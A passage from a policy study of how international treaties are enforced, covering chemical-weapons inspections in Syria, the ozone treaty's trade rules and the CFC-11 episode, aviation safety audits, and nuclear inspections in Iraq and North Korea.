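This was a single case, and nobody has shown that inspectors changed a finding because of it. But later directors could see from it that a large contributor could have them removed within four months. The United States had no more votes than any other member, but it succeeded because of its money and because 43 governments were willing to abstain.

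### Syria, 2013–2021

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and killed many hundreds of people. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes, and on 14 September it agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention the same day. The OPCW's Council and the Security Council both approved the plan on 27 September, before the convention took effect for Syria.

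Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war, and most had been destroyed by that August. The OPCW organised and verified this work, which it had never planned for. The United States had nearly attacked Syria for using chemical weapons, and Bashar al-Assad's government gave them up because of that threat and pressure from Russia, not because of the OPCW's own treaty.

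Syria did not give up all of its chemical weapons. Within months of the first shipments, investigators were looking into attacks with chlorine, an industrial chemical that is illegal to use as a weapon. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people.

According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the OPCW can send a team in less than 24 hours to investigate alleged use of chemical weapons. At first, its team for Syria could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to name the culprit. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 it blamed the government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

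Russia disputed the inquiry's methods and vetoed three draft resolutions to extend it between 24 October and 17 November 2017, so the inquiry closed. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions that February. When the Council approved the removal plan in 2013, it had promised measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply, but imposing them required a new vote, so a veto could block them.

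In April 2018, after another attack, in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead, partly because the reasons for striking one of the sites were doubtful. An inspection could have tested what the three governments believed about that building, but it would not have served the purpose of the strikes, which was to punish the Douma attack.

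Governments that wanted to name the perpetrators then went to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed 71 of the 106 votes. Russia argued that only the Security Council could grant this power. Its opponents replied that the OPCW's duty to uphold the convention already implied the power.

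The new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had prepared the attacks. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference voted by 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and to hold office in the organisation.

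The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had previously had its voting rights suspended. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, which seems fair because Assad's government was fighting for survival and had little use for a vote in The Hague. In 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members stop transferring certain chemicals and equipment to Syria, but each government could decide whether to follow the recommendation.

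### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Assad's officials had declared 26 sites. *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a United Nations summary of a Security Council meeting, gives the OPCW's estimate that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. By January 2026 OPCW teams had visited 23 locations. Mines and unexploded munitions made some of the others dangerous.

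In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, by consensus according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). It was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. An Arabic report in the same newspaper (2026) adds that the new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and let inspectors interview witnesses.

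These discoveries vindicate the OPCW's staff, who had refused for a decade to accept Assad's declaration as complete. They had noticed gaps in his government's account and found traces of chemicals that it could not explain, but they could not find the weapons while he was in power. A cooperative government later helped them do so in about 18 months.

### Declared stockpiles, and the accusations against Russia

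The OPCW's inspectors were most effective where governments had decided to disarm. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last stockpile declared by any member. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes in eight countries. No other international body has verified the elimination of a whole declared class of weapons on this scale.

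Even here the members avoided enforcing the rules against the largest powers. The United States and Russia, which held most of the weapons, both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying them. Expecting this, the Conference had voted 101 to 1 in 2011, with only Iran opposed, to let them continue under closer reporting, without declaring either in breach. This was probably sensible, since both were spending heavily on destruction and no penalty would have sped it up. The members might have been less patient with a smaller state that missed the deadline for worse reasons.

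Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. Britain says Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury the following year. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, the British government also accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Ukraine had just published its own investigation, and Britain reported that OPCW staff had confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards. Britain asked the OPCW to follow with an independent finding on who was responsible. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

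Such a finding would make the accusation harder to dismiss, but Russia could veto any resulting sanctions in the Security Council. Other members have used the penalties they control. In November 2023 they voted Russia off the Executive Council, where it had sat since 1997. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed its own sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026.

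## From 1987: ozone and aviation, where trade and market access do the enforcing

Britain sanctioned the Russian scientists on its own initiative, and the chemical weapons treaty did not oblige other members to join in. The treaty that protects the ozone layer and the agency that sets civil aviation standards rely more systematically on others to enforce their rules, and the penalty is a loss of trade, loans or landing rights.

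### The ozone treaty's trade ban and its fund

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires governments to cut the production and use of CFCs and similar chemicals.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year and can tighten its rules in two ways. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, explains that an amendment, which adds new chemicals, binds only the governments that ratify it. An adjustment, which speeds up cuts in chemicals already covered, binds every party automatically after a set period.

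States that stay outside the ozone treaty face trade restrictions. *Article 4*, the trade rules published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to ban imports of the original CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to non-parties from 1993. Parties later stopped importing refrigerators and other listed products that contained CFCs. If the fictional state of Marovia stayed out and built refrigerators with CFCs, it could sell them only to other non-parties, and that market would shrink as more countries joined. The ban applies without a vote, so Marovia's friends could not delay it. A non-party can avoid the ban if the parties decide that it is keeping to the treaty's limits anyway. A state that joins the treaty but rejects the controls on a newer chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

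Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, support from a Multilateral Fund paid for by industrialized countries. UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995) put the fund's spending by then at more than $450 million, on over 1,100 projects to eliminate more than 60,000 tonnes of the chemicals, or roughly $7,500 a tonne. China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined in 1991 and 1992, after the fund was created, so the threat of a trade ban was probably not enough to persuade them.

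A party that breaks the rules goes before an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Another party or the treaty's secretariat can raise the case, or the party can report itself. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the party's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

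### Russia's missed deadline

In the mid-1990s Russia was the only former communist country that produced these chemicals, and it was the main supplier to at least 20 of the others. It had to stop making and using CFCs by 1 January 1996. It had met its earlier targets, but only because Russian industry had collapsed. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned the other parties that they might not comply. Russia wanted up to five more years and argued that the fall of the Soviet Union excused the delay because it was beyond Russia's control.

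Russia had asked for relief without formally reporting itself in breach. The Implementation Committee treated the request as a self-reported breach anyway, which Werksman calls a bold step, and Russian officials went along with it. But they could not agree with the committee on monitoring and trade, so the committee's recommendations went to the annual meeting in Vienna that December without Russia's full support.

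There the developing countries asked for tighter limits on Russian exports. They said they wanted to stop the chemicals from being resold, but they also had a commercial interest. Industrialized countries could still lawfully make some CFCs for poorer countries' "basic domestic needs", and several developing countries were competing with Russia for that market.

The resulting decision, UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, allowed Russia to export to industrialized parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, the group of former Soviet republics, as long as Russia made sure they did not resell the chemicals. It recommended that lenders consider helping Russia, which would have to report on its progress every year. Payments should wait until Russia had settled any questions the committee still had. The parties did not extend the deadline, but because it was still three weeks away, they noted that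 Russia was in compliance for 1995. They therefore restricted its trade before it had broken the rule.

The Russian delegate said the restrictions were sanctions. He argued that the parties should have tried assistance and then a caution before anything harsher, and he asked for a vote. The secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision "by consensus" and record the objection. The parties did so without a vote, overriding Russia, which could have vetoed sanctions in the Security Council. They had overridden a lone objector only once before, on a technical matter.

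Russia was too industrialized to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, and owed it more than $54 million. It turned instead to the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that works partly through the World Bank. The facility paid in stages. Its first grant, of $8.6 million, was for replacing the CFCs in spray cans, which was meant to cut Russian consumption by about a tenth of its 1992 level. Before releasing the next set of grants, the facility wanted the ozone secretariat to confirm that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily, so Russia's funding now depended on the opinion of a committee that had no money of its own.

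The parties found Russia in non-compliance for 1996 and expected the same for 1997. According to UNEP, they also noted considerable progress and kept the aid conditional. Russian factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after donor governments had paid through the World Bank to close the production lines. Russia thus took about five extra years, which the parties had refused to grant.

The money probably did more than the trade limits. Werksman expected this in 1996, because the limits were so loosely worded that it was unclear what they banned. Smuggling also weakened them. He cites an estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled everything the EU was allowed to make that year. But Russia wanted the money and had always said it accepted the treaty's aims. Withholding a grant would have had little effect on a government determined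 to keep its factories.

### CFC-11, 2018–2021

Every party had to stop making CFCs by 2010, except for a few permitted uses. The protocol has no inspectors and relies on figures that governments report, so illegal factories do not appear in its records. Their emissions can still be detected by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote stations run by the American agency NOAA to show that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then about half as fast. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have made the rise look up to twice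 as large as it was, but they still suspected unreported new production.

Scientists needed stations closer to the source to locate it. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan for *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They found that eastern mainland China had emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan* put the share at 50 per cent, plus or minus 40 points. Nobody has located the source of the rest. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

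The parties asked their technical experts to investigate and asked governments to share what they knew. China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019, announced stricter enforcement and closed some illegal plants. The parties did not declare China in breach or restrict its trade.

Emissions then fell quickly. The table combines estimates from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021).

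| Period | World, tonnes a year (Montzka and colleagues) | Eastern China, tonnes a year (Park and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| Peak years | 69,000 ± 10,000 (2014–2018) | about 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019 alone. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the drop from the 2014–2017 average.

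China's crackdown probably caused much of the decline in CFC-11 emissions, but its inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production compared with what the air measurements implied. Park and colleagues also found that emissions of two related chemicals had fallen a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018, so some of the decline may have started before the first paper came out in May 2018. Foam made in those years will leak CFC-11 for decades.

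Foreign scientists made the breach public, and the Chinese government acted against its own companies. It had signed the treaty and had little reason to protect small foam makers who were breaking Chinese law. This was hardly borrowed enforcement, because no outsider imposed a penalty. If the government had run the factories itself, it might have responded to the same papers only with a denial.

### Aviation audits and landing rights

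The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, sets minimum standards for pilots, aircraft and airports under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council of 36 states adopts them by a two-thirds vote. A government that cannot or will not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, so the standards are less binding than adjustments to the ozone treaty.

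Since 1999 ICAO has audited the aviation authorities of all its members. The auditors check whether a government has proper laws, enough trained inspectors and a sound way of licensing airlines. They can flag a "significant safety concern" for other governments to see, but ICAO cannot ground an airline. The Chicago Convention sets penalties for defying a ruling in a formal dispute, but none for doing badly in an audit.

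Other governments can keep that airline out. A foreign airline needs permission to land, and under Article 33 of the convention a government has to recognize another country's certificates only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to, and it puts those that fall short of ICAO standards in "Category 2". Airlines from these countries may keep their existing American routes but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, which sometimes covers every airline a country licenses. Some proposals for an international AI agency copy this division of labour between ICAO and national regulators.

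The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, and Delta had to stop selling seats on flights operated by its partner Aeroméxico. Mexico amended its aviation law, and its aviation authority worked to correct the faults with technical help from the FAA, which restored the top rating in September 2023.

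Unlike Marovia in its dispute over inspections, Mexico could not gain from delay, because its airlines lost business every month that the rating stayed down. Those losses gave the airlines good reason to press their government to fix the problem.

### When the offender is the market

Enforcement through trade and market access works best when outsiders control something a state needs and the state can comply without giving up much. Chemical companies were already selling substitutes for CFCs, and the FAA could advise Mexican officials on running a better inspectorate. A government that wants a nuclear weapon has no harmless substitute for it, so others would have to offer something as valuable as the weapon.

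Outsiders also lose their influence once they cut a state off. The FAA downgraded Russia in April 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, but the United States had closed its airspace to Russian airlines the month before, so the downgrade took nothing further away.

A state that is itself the largest market or producer is even harder to press. If China had refused to act on CFC-11, the parties could have suspended its right to trade in the listed chemicals, but the illegal gas was probably going into foam inside China. To do real damage, they would have had to block Chinese goods, at great cost to their own importers and consumers. China cooperated, so they never had to decide whether to do that.

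Even countries with large markets can come under pressure from foreign regulators. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the FAA at first let the aircraft keep flying. China grounded it on 11 March, the European Union followed on the 12th, and the United States gave way on the 13th. Nobody had the power to downgrade the FAA, but foreign regulators could ban an American aircraft from their airspace, and their airlines could manage without it for a while.

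A common objection is that this system lets rich markets make the rules. The FAA rates other countries, but no foreign regulator rates the FAA with similar effect. While Mexico was in Category 2, American airlines could still add flights to Mexican cities, so the FAA's decision helped their business. Many of the countries on the European list are poor, and a ban by one of them would barely affect a large American or European airline.

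Defenders reply that the FAA tests countries against standards adopted by ICAO's council, which includes poorer states, and that a downgraded country can regain its rating by meeting those standards. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, and in 1995 they were the ones who pushed for stricter limits on Russia. The reply is stronger for ozone than for aviation, because American and European officials still decide which countries to assess, how strictly to apply ICAO's standards and when to lift a restriction.

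## 1991–2024: inspections in Iraq and North Korea

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq to make it withdraw. Iraq's nuclear industry seemed to be in order at the time. According to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament (1990), IAEA inspectors visited that November and concluded that they could account for all the material under safeguards. They were probably right about that material, but after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, inspectors learned that the country had been hiding a nuclear weapons programme for about a decade.

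### Undeclared buildings at a declared site

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed the required safeguards agreement and admitted inspectors on schedule. Thome (1992), who served on the IAEA team that later dismantled Iraq's secret nuclear programme, writes that the agency knew only what it had learned from two inspections a year at the Tuwaitha research centre. Baute (2004) explains in *Timeline Iraq* that much of the secret work took place at the same centre, in buildings that Iraq had not declared. The model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, limited routine inspections to agreed points, so inspectors had no right to enter those buildings during routine inspections.

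The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had not looked for evidence that would justify one. Baute, who headed the agency's Iraq office, blames governments in general for assuming that signatories would comply with the treaty. He thinks public sources and other countries' information could have revealed Iraq's intentions in the late 1980s, if anyone had put them together.

Declared material was not entirely safe either. In 1995 Iraq admitted that, after invading Kuwait, it had started trying to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards. Inspections were months apart, so Iraq might have finished before inspectors next counted the fuel if the war had not interrupted the work.

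### Resolution 687

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, set cease-fire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Twelve Council members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

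The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, covered the rest and could choose further sites for both bodies to inspect, without needing a vote or a complaint from another state. According to a UN history of the commission, inspectors could travel without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record and take samples out of the country. Iraq at first rejected these rules as an infringement of its sovereignty. It accepted them in May 1991 under pressure from the Council, including an implied threat of renewed war.

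As a further penalty, other countries could not buy Iraq's oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. The United States and Britain later argued that a serious breach of the cease-fire would revive the Council's earlier permission to use force, while Russia, France and China thought that only the Council could decide this.

By March 1998, according to the UN (1998), UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The Security Council had allowed 45 days for the IAEA's own demolition work. Baute writes that this work was practically finished by early 1994, when no weapons-usable uranium or plutonium remained in Iraq.

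### Eight years of obstruction

Iraq's first nuclear declaration, in April 1991, listed only material the IAEA already knew about. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraqi crews buried equipment for enriching uranium, dug it up again and moved it around the country by convoy. When inspectors found it at a military camp, guards stopped them at the front gate while trucks left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

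Iraq also denied having had a biological weapons programme until 1995, by which time inspectors had collected evidence of one. In August that year Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq hurried to disclose more before he could, and handed over large quantities of documents. Although inspectors had the right to go anywhere, they needed four years and Kamel's defection to get a reasonably full account.

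In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons, along with the records. The inspectors then could not tell a missile that Iraq had destroyed from one that it had hidden, and Iraq would have had trouble proving its account even if it later told the truth. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war, notes that UNSCOM never managed to verify what had happened to seven Iraqi-built missiles.

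UNSCOM also had to bargain for access it already had a right to. In 1996 its head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq considered sensitive. The Washington Institute, an American research group, reports that the United States and other allies saw this as a concession. When UNSCOM began to study Iraq's methods of concealment, some permanent members of the Security Council became uneasy about its tough approach and worried that it might lead to American military action.

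### The spying charge and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi military communications. Such eavesdropping went well beyond looking for banned weapons, and suggested that the United States might have used UNSCOM to help find bombing targets. UNSCOM's leaders denied working for any government.

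UNSCOM's reliance on governments for staff and equipment had made this kind of misuse easier. Governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice its own annual spending of about $25–30 million. Many inspectors were on loan from their governments, and American U-2 spy planes took its aerial photographs. But UNSCOM could hardly have managed without this help. Baute also credits secret information from governments with some of the IAEA's most important discoveries.

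In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that her government did not accept that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. This gave Saddam Hussein less reason to cooperate with inspectors, although he had obstructed them long before. By 1998 Iraq saw little prospect of getting the oil embargo lifted, because any permanent member of the UN Security Council could keep it in place with a veto.

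Iraq stopped cooperating in stages from August 1998. In December, UNSCOM's second head, Richard Butler of Australia, reported that Iraq was still obstructing the inspectors' work. The inspectors left hours before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes. The strikes punished Iraq but also ended the inspections, and Iraq kept intrusive inspectors out for nearly four years.

### The inspectors' reports before the 2003 war

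In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, an arrangement meant to avoid another spying dispute. Iraq refused to admit them until the autumn of 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade.

On 7 March 2003 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Council that his teams had found no evidence of the mobile laboratories or underground weapons plants that governments had described. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the range limit, and eventually destroyed more than 60. Blix thought settling the remaining questions would take months. The same day the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, though he also wanted more time. Less than two weeks later the United States and Britain invaded without a new Council vote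 authorizing force.

The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no stockpiles. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his programmes once sanctions ended. The inspectors had been right about the weapons, but they could not guarantee that Iraq would stay disarmed without monitoring.

### A power that came from winning a war

Baute concludes that inspections work and have no substitute. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* argues that inspectors uncovered the programme only because defeat had forced Iraq to let them in. Both are partly right. UNSCOM and the IAEA disarmed a government that tried hard to stop them, which no other inspectorate in this history has done. Even when Iraq secretly destroyed its own weapons, it probably did so partly because it feared inspectors would find them.

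But nobody could have negotiated these powers in peacetime. In 1991 a coalition had just defeated Iraq's army, Iraq had no protector among the permanent members, and the embargo was already in place. Once the permanent members disagreed about what they wanted, UNSCOM's legal rights became much less useful. The 2003 invasion showed that force also did not guarantee that governments would use the inspectors' conclusions.

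Disarmament doesn't always require such pressure. South Africa had secretly dismantled seven nuclear devices by 1991 and disclosed them two years later, according to an inspector's account published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023). The IAEA had to verify disarmament that the government had already chosen.

### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA improved its ordinary safeguards where existing agreements allowed, such as by using satellite images and information from governments. It needed new consent from states to get more access, so in May 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol for them to sign. The protocol is meant to let inspectors give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021).

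| | INFCIRC/153, routine inspection | Additional Protocol | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also mines, fuel research, all buildings on nuclear sites and the manufacture of key equipment | Any record that inspectors ask for |
| Access | Agreed points at declared plants | Anywhere on a nuclear site, plus some places outside | Anywhere |
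| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours during a visit to the same site | None |
| Power to destroy equipment | No | No | Yes |
| New penalties | None | None | Embargo until the Council is satisfied |

The Protocol would have let inspectors into the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. It would help less with Marovia's undeclared plant, which is not on a nuclear site. Inspectors could ask to take environmental samples there, in which tiny particles of uranium or plutonium can reveal what the plant has handled. If Marovia said it could not provide access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way, perhaps with samples from nearby.

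States do not have to sign the Additional Protocol, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only a safeguards agreement, and one based on INFCIRC/153 is enough. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft from an NPT review conference that calls signing the "sovereign decision" of each state but says the Protocol is binding once in force. Brazil objects to making it the standard, arguing that a voluntary measure should not become an obligation. Many states without nuclear weapons also resent accepting more inspections while the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The EU nevertheless regards the Protocol, together with a safeguards agreement, as the current standard for verification.

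Most governments have accepted the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 144 states with a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, out of 191 with safeguards agreements. Of the 144, 138 have agreements covering all their peaceful nuclear material, and the other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The remaining 47 states, including Brazil, have no Protocol in force. A government planning a secret programme has an obvious reason to stay outside the Protocol.

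### North Korea refuses a special inspection

In February 1992, five years before the Protocol, the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency could already use special inspections to look for undeclared material. North Korea soon tested this power. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990.

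The inspectors took swipe samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Separated plutonium changes in composition at a known rate as it ages, so its makeup shows when it was last purified. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years, so it might have had more than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two buildings that seemed to store waste from the work. Samples of the waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had made.

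On 9 February 1993 Blix, then the IAEA's director, demanded a special inspection of the two sites. The agency had never demanded one from an unwilling state. North Korea called the buildings military sites and refused. On 25 February the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT.

The Board acted quickly, finding on 1 April that North Korea was in non-compliance and referring the case to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions. In May the Council passed a resolution that only "calls upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained because it wanted negotiations. South Korea and Japan also had reason to fear what North Korea might do if the Council pressed it too hard.

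The United States began direct talks with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect. A year later, North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The Board then suspended most technical aid, a penalty it could impose itself. North Korea left the IAEA three days later, though the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement still bound it.

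### The 1994 deal and the withdrawal

American officials considered bombing Yongbyon and pressed for sanctions. Talks resumed after former President Jimmy Carter visited North Korea. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two power reactors, which would be harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. North Korea could put off the disputed inspection until much of the first reactor was complete.

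The 1994 Agreed Framework rewarded a breach, as critics said, but it also stopped North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years, which neither the IAEA Board nor the Security Council had managed. The fuel rods already removed from the reactor, which held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, stayed under seal. However, the deal did not resolve how much plutonium North Korea had separated earlier, and it did not give inspectors free access to the rest of the country.

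The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and halted the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, again announced its withdrawal from the NPT (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, 2026). It claimed the withdrawal took effect the next day, because it had used up all but one day of the required notice period in 1993. Other governments disputed the calculation, and the treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea has left.

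The Board referred the case to the Council again in February 2003. The Council discussed it in April and expressed concern. North Korea reprocessed the fuel rods, and on 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later the Council imposed its first Chapter VII sanctions on the country.

| Date | Event | Time since the Board's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 1993 | IAEA demands a special inspection | – |
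| 1 April 1993 | Board finds non-compliance and refers the case | 0 |
| 11 May 1993 | Council calls on North Korea to comply, without a penalty | 40 days |
| 10 June 1994 | Board suspends most technical aid | 14 months |
| 21 October 1994 | United States and North Korea sign the Agreed Framework | 18 months |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal for the second time | 9 years 9 months |
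| 12 February 2003 | Board refers the case again | 9 years 10 months |
| 9 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 13 years 6 months |
| 14 October 2006 | Council imposes Chapter VII sanctions | 13 years 6 months |

The freeze covered most of the 13 and a half years, so not all of that time was idle delay. But the Council took no binding action after either referral, when sanctions might still have deterred a test, and acted only once North Korea had the bomb. The test embarrassed China, which had asked North Korea not to carry it out and now voted for sanctions.

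The first sanctions covered arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. After more tests, the Security Council banned most North Korean exports, including coal, and capped oil supplies. The sanctions made the nuclear programme more expensive but did not stop it, and North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test in September 2017. China accounted for most of North Korea's trade and could decide how strictly to apply the sanctions.

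### The end of the sanctions panel

In 2009 the Security Council created a Panel of Experts to monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The panel investigated ship-to-ship oil transfers, front companies and theft by hackers, and published what it found. It had no power to enter North Korea or punish anyone, but its reports were issued in the UN's name, and it included an expert from each of the Council's permanent members.

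The sanctions have no end date, but the Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the mandate ended on 30 April. Russia said that the sanctions were outdated and wanted the Council to review them regularly. The Panel had been examining reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine, which the sanctions forbid. Russia could not have repealed the sanctions without the agreement of the other permanent members, but its veto was enough to end the Panel's reporting on breaches.

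In October 2024, 11 governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking. The team has good access to its members' intelligence, and no veto can end its mandate. But it has no UN authority, and its members are all either the United States or its allies and partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its reports more easily than the Panel's.

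The IAEA has not had inspectors in North Korea since 2009. One of its aims, according to its *Safeguards in 2025*, is to stay ready to return if asked. According to the Brazilian news report *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026), the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that North Korea was continuing its weapons programme in breach of UN Security Council resolutions.

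## 2002–2026: Iran, and sanctions that return without a vote

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building two nuclear plants it had not declared. The plant at Natanz would enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, if enrichment continues long enough, material for a bomb. The plant at Arak would make heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and inspectors had been visiting its declared sites for years.

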